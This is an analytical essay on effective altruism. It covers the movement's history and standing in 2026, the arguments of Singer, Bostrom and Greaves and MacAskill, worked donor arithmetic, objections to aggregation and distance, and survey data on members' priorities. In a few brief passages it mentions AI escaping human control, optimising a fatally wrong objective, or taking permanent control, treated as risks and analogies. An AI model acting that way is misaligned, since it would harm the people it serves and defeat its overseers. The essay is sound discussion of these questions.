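# Effective altruism as a case of reflection turning mild concern into overriding commitment

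## What effective altruism is, and what it is said to show

Effective altruism, or EA, is an intellectual project and a social movement. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then give some of their own money and time accordingly. It began among philosophers and students at Oxford around 2009 and has spread into philanthropy, animal advocacy, politics and the AI industry. Most members start from impartiality, which means counting equal interests equally, no matter who has them or where or when they live.

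The argument behind effective altruism dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He likened people in rich countries who ignore a distant famine to someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. David Edmonds, who wrote a book about the pond argument, says in The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?* that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, found it "totally compelling". In 2009 they built an organisation on it, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they judge highly effective. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, followed in 2011. According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people chose the movement's name by vote later that year, on 3 December, while founding an umbrella body,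 the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruists first focused on global poverty. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), recalls that the Oxford students wanted every pound they gave to do the most good, and found that some charities were hundreds of times more effective than others. Members then took up animal suffering, especially on factory farms, and later catastrophes that could end the human species, such as nuclear war, bioterrorism or an AI that escapes human control. Some of them hold that losing all future generations would be far worse than any present harm, so preventing it should come first. This is a strong form of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority.

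Members differ widely on which problem they think should get the most resources. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, while global health and development has for years received much more money. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of the donations that EA-style giving organisations move: about half to global health, 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from 20 per cent a year earlier) and 10 per cent to animal welfare.

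MacAskill deliberately leaves open how much a member of the movement must give. A person can do more good by devoting more resources to it or by making better use of what she already devotes, and his definition of effective altruism includes only better use. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition. So someone who switches her usual £100 a year from a local charity to mosquito nets is fully practising effective altruism, even though her concern for other people may not have changed.

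### Size and standing in 2026

The movement is small. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted about 58,000 people who explored EA through the Centre's programmes in 2025, some only by clicking a link in a newsletter. About 10,000 were actively involved, and 4,900 were starting to take substantial steps, mostly people who had attended an EA Global conference. Giving What We Can reported in *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) that it had passed 10,000 holders of its 10 per cent pledge.

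Its influence is out of proportion to those numbers, partly because its money is concentrated. Two bodies move about 80 per cent of the donations: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell's own figures, which Singer cites, it has directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and that money will save an estimated 340,000 lives. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* leader reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, notes that effective altruists also helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should control its development.

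Growth has resumed only recently. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's most visible donors, of fraud. The rough figures in *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggest that grantmaking declined from that year, and engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024. Engagement rose by 20 to 25 per cent at every level in 2025, after what the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes as the first concerted effort to grow the community since FTX. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and officials in the Trump administration blamed effective altruism for the idea. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, spoke on Fox News of a deeply rooted and dystopian ideology. His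 department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the news site Axios obtained a memo circulating in the White House whose author called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian (Yáñez-Richards, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026). Amodei, whom AFP describes as a key figure in EA's early days, now keeps his distance from the movement. Robinson told AFP in November that the movement was nonetheless "on an up", and that the scrutiny had made people curious.

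### The claim, and the evidence it needs

Most people have some mild concern for strangers, animals or people not yet born. Writers on ethics and on AI often cite effective altruists as people whose concern grew through reflection, which here means examining one's values by argument, checking them for consistency and revising them accordingly. On this account, their concern became an overriding commitment, one that usually takes priority over their other aims when they conflict.

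Effective altruism interests people who think about AI because a future system might begin with a little care for humans and then examine its own values. If reflection reliably increases mild concern in humans, that is some reason, perhaps a weak one, to hope it would do the same in a machine. The Hindustan Times editorial draws a darker parallel, between an AI that optimises for one fatally wrong objective and a small group of people who do the same.

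The claim is that members began with ordinary mild concern, that argument changed them, and that the resulting commitment overrides their other aims. Each part could be false even if the other two were true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To establish where members started, one needs to know how much they cared and what they did about it before they met the arguments, and to compare them with similar people who never joined. The little biographical evidence on the founding figures suggests that they cared more than average. Singer was one of the few vegetarians at Oxford in 1971 and staged street demonstrations there with papier-mâché chickens. Edmonds says MacAskill "always had activist instincts". These two anecdotes cannot settle whether the same was true of the thousands who came later.

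Crediting argument with the change requires a comparison with people who met the same arguments and did not change. There must be many of them, since Singer's article has long been famous. MacAskill offers an explanation of why so many people began to take Singer's views seriously only after Giving What We Can appeared. Its organisers had tried presenting the pledge as an obligation and as an opportunity, and "opportunity" worked much better. If he is right, the effect of a long-available case for giving depended heavily on how it was presented. Having a group to join probably also helped.

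The Centre's figures do not establish a success rate. Li and colleagues found about 2,700 people in jobs they class as high-impact who had used the Centre's programmes in the previous three years. That is a little under 5 per cent of the 58,000 explorers, but the two figures do not describe one cohort followed over time. Some of the 2,700 already held such jobs when they first came into contact with the Centre, and Li and colleagues expressly decline to credit the programmes with the career changes. Neither figure includes readers who met Singer's argument in a philosophy class, thought it over and went on as before.

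Testing the claim that the commitment overrides other aims requires measuring what members give up when doing good conflicts with comfort, career or family. Membership is a poor measure, since the definition demands no sacrifice. A pledge is somewhat better, but Giving What We Can has donation data for only about 30 per cent of its pledgers and weak evidence that a large proportion of the rest are not meeting the pledge. Even large donations are hard to interpret. In some years Singer gives away between 30 and 50 per cent of his income, he told AP in an interview, and he still lives comfortably, finds the giving fulfilling and feels that it is "not really a sacrifice at all". This is generous by any ordinary standard, but it would show an overriding commitment only if he had to give up something he badly wanted to keep.

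Some effective altruists do not aim at an overriding commitment. Edmonds says that plenty of them think a person should devote a small part of life to maximising good and be free to pursue other projects the rest of the time. A hostile opinion piece in The New Republic, however, repeats critics' old charge that the movement moralises every part of life. Both descriptions probably fit some members, which is a reason to measure how common each type is.

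### Selection and persuasion

Selection or persuasion could explain why effective altruists are committed. People who already cared may have joined a movement that suited them, or the arguments may have made people care more. An observer at a conference would have trouble telling which had happened, since either way the attendees would care a lot and know the arguments well.

Edmonds's history includes both persuasion and selection. In his account, reading Singer persuaded Ord and MacAskill, if his retelling is accurate. But when the movement turned towards long-term risks, it began to attract people from Silicon Valley whose instincts, he thinks, may have differed from those of the original members. Such selection makes the movement's widening concerns weaker evidence of the effects of reflection, because a movement can go from the global poor to animals to future generations by recruiting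 new people at each step, even if no individual member's concerns change.

The two explanations can both be true. If the people who join have ordinary concern for others but an unusual need for their beliefs to be consistent, argument would have changed them but would still leave most other people unmoved. Friends, jobs and standing within the movement may have changed them too, and a member looking back could easily credit the arguments with changes that these other influences caused.

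Even perfect evidence of persuasion would not show how often reflection has this effect, because people picked the case for its outcome. Suppose 1,000 people read Singer's article and 20 of them rearrange their lives. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find that concern grew in every one, and would find the same if 900 had rearranged their lives. Readers who thought hard and ended up caring less never enter the sample. Given good enough evidence about individuals, effective altruism could show that reflection sometimes turns mild concern into an overriding commitment in human beings. That would still be worth knowing, since some people doubt that argument moves anyone.

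### What "caring more" can mean

A person may come to care about more beings. She used to give some weight to human strangers, and now she also gives some to hens, shrimp and people who will live in a thousand years. Singer calls this the "expanding circle", a phrase that, as *Open wallets, empty hearts* notes, he borrowed from the historian William Lecky. She may instead come to care more about each being, so that a stranger's interests count for a tenth as much as her own rather than a hundredth. Or she may care as much as before but do more, because she has learned that acting achieves more than she thought.

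New facts alone can lead people to give much more. Suppose someone counts a stranger's good at one hundredth of her own, and could get 1 unit of good for herself by spending £100. A charity that does 50 units of good with the £100 is worth 0.5 to her (50 × 0.01), so she keeps the money. She then hears of a charity a hundred times as effective, where her £100 would do 5,000 units of good. That is worth 50 to her, so she gives the money away, though she still counts a stranger's good at one hundredth of her own. The Oxford students' discovery about charities was of this kind, and it could explain a good deal of new giving without any moral change.

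The same caution applies to changes of cause. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at the movement's New York conference in October 2026, had found the turn towards AI "a little bit off-putting" and later concluded that he had been totally wrong about it. But he may have revised only his estimate of how dangerous AI is, which does not require caring about anyone new or caring more about anyone.

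## How the arguments get from mild concern to a large claim

Effective altruists rely on three arguments, about distant strangers, animals and people not yet born. Each starts from a premise most readers already accept and reaches a conclusion few of them live by. Such an argument may make a person care more about others, or it may only show her that her existing concern commits her to far more than she had thought.

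### The drowning child

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) uses the example of East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million in total. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its expected share of the cost of developing Concorde was £440 million.

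Singer starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Since people in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths by giving money, he concludes that they ought to keep giving until they would have to sacrifice something comparably important to give more. Singer considers this a duty rather than generosity, so he thinks someone who buys clothes to look well dressed, when the money could have kept a refugee alive, has done something wrong.

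The pond illustrates a weaker version of the principle: we ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a child's death. Singer believes the strong version is correct, which requires people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. This would leave them nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee. He offers the weak version only to show that even a principle he thinks nobody could deny would transform life in rich countries.

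The weak version is the better test of what can follow from mild concern, because a woman who puts herself and her family far ahead of any stranger could accept it. It would still require a lot of her, because there is always another child to help, and each gift is about as small a loss as muddy clothes. She is permitted to stop when the next loss would be significant.

Singer also denies that distance lessens the duty. A child ten yards away may move us more than a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name we will never know, but Singer thinks this is a fact about our psychology that has no bearing on what we ought to do. He grants that people once had a good reason to help their neighbours first, since they could judge their neighbours' needs and reach them. But by 1971 relief organisations had observers and supervisors in famine areas, so he thought this reason had nearly gone.

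The other excuse is that millions of other people could help too. Singer replies that other people standing idle around a pond do not excuse the one who could wade in. Even if £5 from everyone in comfortable circumstances would be enough for all the refugees, he argues, it follows that nobody has to give more than £5 only if everyone else does give £5, and they won't.

### The escalator, and the step to animals

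The pond argument relies on impartiality but gives little reason to accept it. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) tried to provide one with a theory of how ethical reasoning develops. He compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. Once a person has stepped on, how far she travels no longer depends on her will. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know that logical steps would lead from counting to square roots and irrational numbers.

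The ethical escalator starts inside a small group. A woman takes nuts that someone else gathered, and objects when he takes hers. The others ask what the difference is. "It benefits me" will not satisfy them, so she has to offer a reason that anyone in the group could accept, perhaps that the best warriors deserve a larger share. Even if she offers it cynically, she has conceded that her interests do not count for more just because they are hers. Someone can then ask why the interests of her society should count for more than those of the society across the river. If her only answer is that it is *her* society, she is relying on the kind of reason she had to give up in her own case.

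Singer then extends the argument to animals. He argues that stopping at the boundary of species is as arbitrary as stopping at the boundary of race, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A mouse's interest in avoiding pain therefore counts as much as a human's interest in avoiding similar pain. The two lives need not be equally valuable, since people have plans and an interest in ideas, which mice cannot have. Singer draws the line at sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy, because a tree or a mountain has no interests to consider. He is unsure whether oysters are sentient.

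Singer's historical evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Many European states used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. France abolished the practice in 1790, restored it for people from countries that did not give French citizens the same exemption, and dropped that restriction in 1819. Singer sees this as reason overcoming group loyalty, but merchants who wanted secure property abroad would have pressed for the same reform.

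The argument also has a logical gap. Singer's reasoner would contradict herself if she held that her act is right because it benefits her society while a foreigner's act is wrong because it benefits his, but she can consistently hold that *everyone* may put their own society first to some degree. That rule treats all societies alike, and she could defend it to a foreigner. Singer himself notes that ethical systems everywhere recognise special duties to kin on the understanding that my duty to my family is no more important than yours to yours. He regards such rules as useful only so far as they serve everyone's interests, but the demand for consistency does not by itself show that they have no other basis.

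Singer also raises an objection from David Hume, who held that reason can steer the desires we have but cannot give us new ones. Singer admits that virtually nobody gives strangers as much consideration as their own family, though most people can reason well. If Hume was right, reasoning might make a person's opinions fully impartial without changing her desires. But Hume's objection applies only to arguments meant to make people care more. Reason may still steer an existing desire, and a weak desire steered by the right facts can lead to very large gifts.

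### One donor's arithmetic

Suppose a donor earns $60,000 a year and can give to people who each live on $600 a year. Assume that the value of money is logarithmic, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income, so it is worth 100 times as much to a recipient as to the donor. Assume also that there are enough recipients for every dollar she gives to go to someone still living on about $600.

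Let *w* be the weight she gives to a stranger's well-being relative to her own. When she has *c* dollars left, the next dollar is worth 1/*c* to her if she keeps it and *w*/600 if she gives it away. She gives until the two are equal, which leaves her with *c* = 600/*w* dollars.

If she counts a stranger at one hundredth of herself (*w* = 0.01), she keeps $60,000 and gives nothing. At 0.02 she keeps $30,000 and gives away half her income. At 0.1 she keeps $6,000 and gives away $54,000, though she still counts herself ten times as much as any stranger. Someone who saw only her bank statements would probably think she cared about strangers as much as about herself. If she really did (*w* = 1), she would keep $600 and live as the recipients do, which Singer's strong principle would also require.

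The number of people she can help greatly affects how much she gives. If there are only a few, her gifts soon make them better off, so a further dollar helps them less. The table shows her total gift when she divides it equally among the recipients.

| Weight on a stranger (*w*) | 1 recipient | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | No practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
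| 0.02 | $588 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1 | $4,909 | $27,000 | $49,091 | $54,000 |
| 1 | $29,700 | $54,000 | $58,812 | $59,400 |

Her concern for any one stranger stays the same along each row. At *w* = 0.1, she gives about 8 per cent of her income when there is one poor person and 90 per cent when there are a great many. The whole increase comes from aggregation, which means adding up benefits to many individuals.

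Learning of a better charity can also lead someone to give who would otherwise have refused, as in the earlier £100 example. If the charity does ten times as much good with a dollar as the recipients could do with the cash, the donor at *w* = 0.01 goes from giving nothing to giving $54,000.

A second donor with the same income simply wants to give away 2 per cent of it. She gives $1,200, and would give the same amount whether there were one recipient or a billion, whether they lived on $600 or $6,000, and even if the best charity were ten times as good as she had thought. News about effectiveness may change which charity she chooses, but not how much she gives. Her concern is also mild, and her answers to a questionnaire might well look the same as those of the first donor at *w* = 0.02, who gives 25 times as much.

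The first donor wants strangers to be better off, so the more she can do for them, the more reason she has to give. The second donor wants to do her share. Singer could ask her why her share should be 2 per cent when most people give nothing, and she might come to see her concern as being for the strangers themselves. That would be a real change in her values, which the arithmetic alone could not produce.

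So mild concern grows into a large commitment only if the weight a person gives to others' well-being applies again to each additional person and each additional dollar. The example leaves out children, savings and the effect of poverty on a person's ability to earn, all of which would reduce the gifts. It would still take a great many such corrections to bring $54,000 down to $1,200.

### People not yet born

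The longtermist argument adds far more people to the sum. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humans settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once. Each second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

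Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters much more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, so whether settlement happens matters much more than when. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being should therefore put reducing that risk ahead of everything else. Bostrom's argument assumes that one person's happiness counts no less when many others are happy too, and that a good is worth about the same whenever it comes.

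In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) replaced this sketch with a comparison of costs. They argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future, which begins perhaps a century from now. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions people now face, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They mean decisions about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money on doing good, and which career an individual should choose.

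In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their measure of near-future benefit. Bednets save a life for around $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. For far-future benefit, they estimate how many people are still to come. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ more lives, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years with ten billion lives in each century. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, roughly the number expected from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they think is still too cautious. The main estimate depends on small chances of enormous populations, and whether such chances should guide anyone's choices is a separate dispute.

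For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by 1 in a trillion. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the last row of the table. They use the same method for asteroids and pandemics.

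| $100 spent on | Lives gained, main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and the estimate for AI safety rests on the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their inputs are judgements. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that chance, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, and the same money spent on bednets would save far more. Greaves and MacAskill call it unreasonable to believe both figures but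 acknowledge that this is contentious.

The claim is also narrower than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill think it holds at the low level of spending when they wrote, but are not sure it would still hold if the world were already putting a tenth of its output into such work. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

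A person can follow this argument without feeling strongly about future people. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them with the population of Asia, which matters more than that of a small town only because it is larger. Suppose someone counts a future person at one millionth of a person alive today. On the low estimate, $100 of AI safety work gains a million future lives. She values these as much as one present life, which is still forty times what the same money achieves through bednets. On the restricted estimate, the AI safety work is worth only 0.0001 of a present life to her, so she should buy bednets.

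As with the two donors, the form of the concern matters more than its strength. The argument can survive a *fixed* discount of one millionth, but not a small discount that compounds. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and a steady population lasting a million years adds up to only about a hundred years' worth of people. The restricted figure for AI falls from 100 lives to about 0.01, below the figure for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest compounding rate would defeat their case. They reply that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject such discounting, because it makes a person's well-being count for less because of when she lives. Many people's concern for the future may nonetheless fade steadily over the generations.

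### Does distance matter after all?

Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, objects that a child in a nearby pond and a refugee in Bengal differ in too many respects to show anything about distance. In "Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?" (2000), she tries to vary only the distance. A traveller abroad can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that scoops the child out. In one version the pond is beside her, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. In both, only she knows of the danger and can help. Kamm judges that the traveller has a stronger duty to the child beside her.

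Not everyone shares this judgement. Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that in rescue cases we respond mostly to how conspicuous the need is, and that conspicuousness has no moral importance. Singer would add that the strength of an intuition is poor evidence that it is correct. In *Outsiders*, his essay on obligations across borders, he points out that thinkers in other times and places found it just as obvious that they had special duties to people of their own race or religion.

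Even if Kamm is right, distance would have to matter a great deal to change the donor's giving much. If it halved the weight she gives to a stranger, from 0.1 to 0.05, she would keep $12,000 instead of $6,000 and still give away 80 per cent of her income. She would give nothing only if distance cut the weight to 0.01. Kamm's view is a stronger objection to Singer's claim about duty, because a person could have a strict duty to help the near child but be free to choose whether to help the far one.

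### Adding up persons

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek attacked aggregation. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of living. He argues that none of the six stands to lose more than one life, so he does not see for whom it would be five times worse if the five died.

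Critics soon replied that on this view one should also toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon later gave a reason for saving the larger group without adding up people's well-being. If one life balances another, a second person on one side must make some difference, or we would be treating her as if she were not there. This is enough to justify saving five rather than one, but it does not show that a huge number of small benefits can outweigh one large loss. Many philosophers who would save the five deny this.

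The donor's gifts involve that. Her first $600 costs her about 0.01 of a unit of well-being. If it all goes to one person, it doubles his income and gains him 0.69, so his claim is far stronger than hers when the two are compared one to one. But by the time she is down to $6,000, she has lost a total of 2.3 units, and no recipient has gained nearly as much. Someone who refuses to add up benefits across people can therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they compare the loss from each gift with its recipient's gain or the donor's total loss with any one person's gain.

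Longtermism depends more heavily on aggregation. A hundred dollars spent on AI safety changes each future person's prospects by perhaps one part in a trillion, which is less than a child gains from a bednet. Future people outweigh the child only because there are so many of them, so someone who agrees with Taurek has little reason to accept longtermism.

### People who may never exist

If humanity dies out next year, the people who would have been born later will never exist, so it is hard to say who has lost the happiness those lives would have contained. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Southan (2022) notes that it is controversial whether adding worthwhile lives to the population is good in itself.

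Greaves and MacAskill accept that preventing extinction may lose most of its value on person-affecting views. They turn to a different kind of catastrophe, in which an AI, or a dictator using AI, takes permanent control and a vast population lives on under bad rule. Many people will live in the future whether or not this happens, so what is at stake is how well they live. Most person-affecting views can take that into account, except the narrowest, which treat two futures containing different people as incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible for that reason.

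Asteroids are the risk that scientists can estimate best, but the case for spending to prevent impacts depends on the contested assumption that creating people has value. To avoid that assumption, Greaves and MacAskill have to rest their case on AI, where their numbers are largely guesswork.

People who care only about those now alive may still have reason to work on preventing extinction. Bostrom pointed out that a sudden extinction would deprive the six billion people then living of perhaps forty years of life each, on average. He concluded that for someone with a person-affecting view, reducing the risk is "a very important but not completely dominating concern". The figures Greaves and MacAskill use for AI support his conclusion. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, their cautious assumptions imply that $1 billion would save 80,000 of them in expectation. That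 is about $12,500 each, roughly three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the cost falls to $250 per life. A person may therefore put AI first without coming to care about future people.

### Rejecting the conclusion

Singer expects readers to object that his conclusion would change ordinary morality too drastically. He answers that how people actually judge doesn't affect whether he is right, and that his conclusion stands unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the reasoning.

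A reader may well reject Singer's principle. The usual way to settle a conflict between a general principle and a judgement about a particular case is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for adjusting our principles and judgements until they fit together. Either may give way, so a woman who is certain that she does nothing wrong by living on an ordinary salary can take that as evidence that the principle is false, much as Singer takes the pond case as evidence that it is true. She may still care about strangers, and decide that people have a duty to rescue in emergencies and a much looser duty to relieve poverty.

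Singer could say, with some justification, that her judgement is suspect because it suits her, and because habit and evolution would have produced it whether or not it was true. But in *The Expanding Circle* he warns that such explanations could discredit too much, since people's other moral beliefs, including the conviction that one must save the child in the pond, also have biological and cultural origins.

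In that book he defends equal consideration as the only rational basis for ethics. He argues that anyone who proposes another principle is either expressing a preference, which deserves no more weight than anyone else's, or appealing to moral truths that exist apart from anyone's interests, which he finds mysterious. A critic can ask which of these equal consideration is. He replies that it relies only on the fact that we have interests and can take a point of view from which our own are no more important than anyone else's. But being able to take that point of view does not oblige anyone to act from it when doing so requires a great sacrifice.

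Reflection can thus reveal a conflict between a person's beliefs but leave open how to resolve it. She may give more to strangers, or she may decide that distance matters or that benefits to different people cannot be added together. She may even conclude that she would wade into the pond only because the sight of the child would upset her, and that she cares less about children in general than she had believed. Experiments can test which of these responses people tend to have, but the answer cannot be deduced from Singer's premises.

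Singer later conceded part of this in a postscript replying to the philosopher John Arthur. Arthur held that we are entitled to give our own interests extra weight because they are ours, and Singer still disagreed. But he accepted that his weak principle was too weak, because it lets each reader decide what counts as morally significant. He had assumed readers would agree that fashionable clothes don't count, but he now allowed that some people might think they do "without being obviously irrational".

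## What surveys of members show

The Effective Altruism Survey, run every year or two since the mid-2010s, is the main source on what members believe. Its respondents are people who saw a link and chose to fill in the form. In 2017, those who helped spread the link included the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators and the writer of the blog Slate Star Codex (Hurford and Barnett, 2017). The sample probably leans towards people who follow such outlets, and a change in who spreads the link can look like a change in members' opinions.

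Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and may give the top rating to more than one cause. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, about one in six of those who gave a top rating gave it to several causes. The ratings show where respondents think the movement's money and effort should go, but do not measure how much they care about anyone or how much they cared before they joined.

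### Priorities in 2024

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey, down from about 3,000 in 2022. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that AI risk and global health shared first place and that animal welfare had joined the leading group.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
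| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015 global health was well ahead of every other cause. Since then only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily.

Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. On average they gave 36.6 per cent to near-term work for humans, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to near-term work for animals and 10.0 per cent to everything else. (These figures add up to 106 per cent, so they must be approximate.) Highly engaged respondents gave more to longtermist causes than the less engaged did (38.9 against 29.7 per cent) and less to near-term work for humans (29.6 against 45.8 per cent).

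So even highly engaged respondents gave more than half, on average, to people and animals in the near term. The longtermist category also explicitly included global catastrophic risks, which a person can want to reduce for the sake of people alive today.

Members are split on longtermism. In 2022, 46 per cent agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. Average agreement was slightly lower in 2024, and members still formed two camps with fewer people in between. About 70 per cent rated AI risk at or near the top, so many members must give it that rating without accepting the strong longtermist claim.

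Members are also divided on risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its expected value. In 2022, 37 per cent endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if it made them more likely to achieve nothing, and 41 per cent did not. Yet 66 per cent were comfortable supporting projects with a low chance of success and a high impact. Presumably many will support some projects that are likely to fail but don't want to commit everything to them.

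Members have moved a long way from common opinion about ants. In 2022, 56 per cent thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that ants can feel pain or have other good or bad experiences, and 17 per cent disagreed. About a third put the chance above 50 per cent. Agreement had risen a little by 2024. People who held these views tended to rate animal welfare higher.

Members' beliefs generally fit their priorities fairly well. In the 2022 data, agreement with four ideas (longtermism, risk neutrality, low-probability projects and the future importance of digital minds) explained 30 per cent of the variation in how far people preferred longtermist to near-term causes. This fit would be expected if members followed the arguments to their conclusions, but also if they picked up a cause and its usual justification together from their friends.

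### Changes of cause

In the 2019 survey, 42 per cent of 1,944 respondents said they now put a different cause first than when they joined. Of those who had switched, 57 per cent, or just under a quarter of all respondents, had moved away from global poverty. Slightly more than half of those who had switched chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause.

Of the respondents who chose the long-term future, 45 per cent had kept the same priority since joining the movement, compared with 84 per cent of those who chose global poverty. Argument may have persuaded the longtermists who had not switched before they joined, but nothing that happened inside the movement can explain their choice.

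People may misremember what they once thought, so asking the same people twice is better. Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who filled in both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Between the two, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level, a net gain of 29. Other work on the far future had a net gain of 14. Poverty had a net loss of 8, since 17 people lowered it and 9 raised it, and politics had a net loss of 13. At least 19 of the 36 who raised AI did not lower poverty, so much of the movement towards AI added to people's existing concerns.

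This is evidence that individuals changed their minds, though the sample is small and the period only two years. Comparing long-standing members with newcomers is less reliable. In 2017, those who had joined by 2013 were less favourable to poverty work than more recent recruits, but in 2015 the newcomers were the less favourable group. Hurford and Barnett conclude that the 2017 gap may reflect what different intakes believed when they joined, rather than members gradually changing their views.

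Departures can produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 people join, 800 for poverty and 200 for AI, and nobody changes their mind. If half the poverty group leaves and everyone in the AI group stays, AI's share of the membership rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The survey rarely reaches people who have left. Matching respondents across two surveys does not solve this, because only people still in touch with the movement are likely to answer the second time.

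Engagement is just as hard to interpret. Highly engaged members favour AI more, and in 2019 they were also more likely to have changed cause. Years of discussion may have persuaded them, but people who already favour AI will also find more jobs and events within the movement. Someone who works for a large health charity may be equally committed but have less to do with the movement. Jobs are probably not the whole explanation, since people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes in 2022, and anyone with an income can take the pledge.

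Even a genuine change of cause does not show that a member's concern has grown. Someone who moves from malaria to AI may have revised only her estimate of the danger from AI, and may work no harder and give no more than before. Growing support for animal welfare is somewhat better evidence of widening concern, because a person has to care at least a little about hens before she will spend money on them, but she may have cared about them long before she joined.

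### Why members say they joined

A supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24 asked roughly 600 members what had drawn them in. Most said the movement's abstract ideas had mattered more than the causes it worked on. It also asked whether they would have joined if the movement had done little on the cause they then cared about most. Of those who answered, 57 per cent thought it at least probable that they would have, and 32 per cent thought they probably would not have.

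These answers support the view that reasoning brought people in, but the respondents have since spent years in a community that admires reasoning. A third of them also seem to have already had a cause when they arrived and looked for others who shared it.

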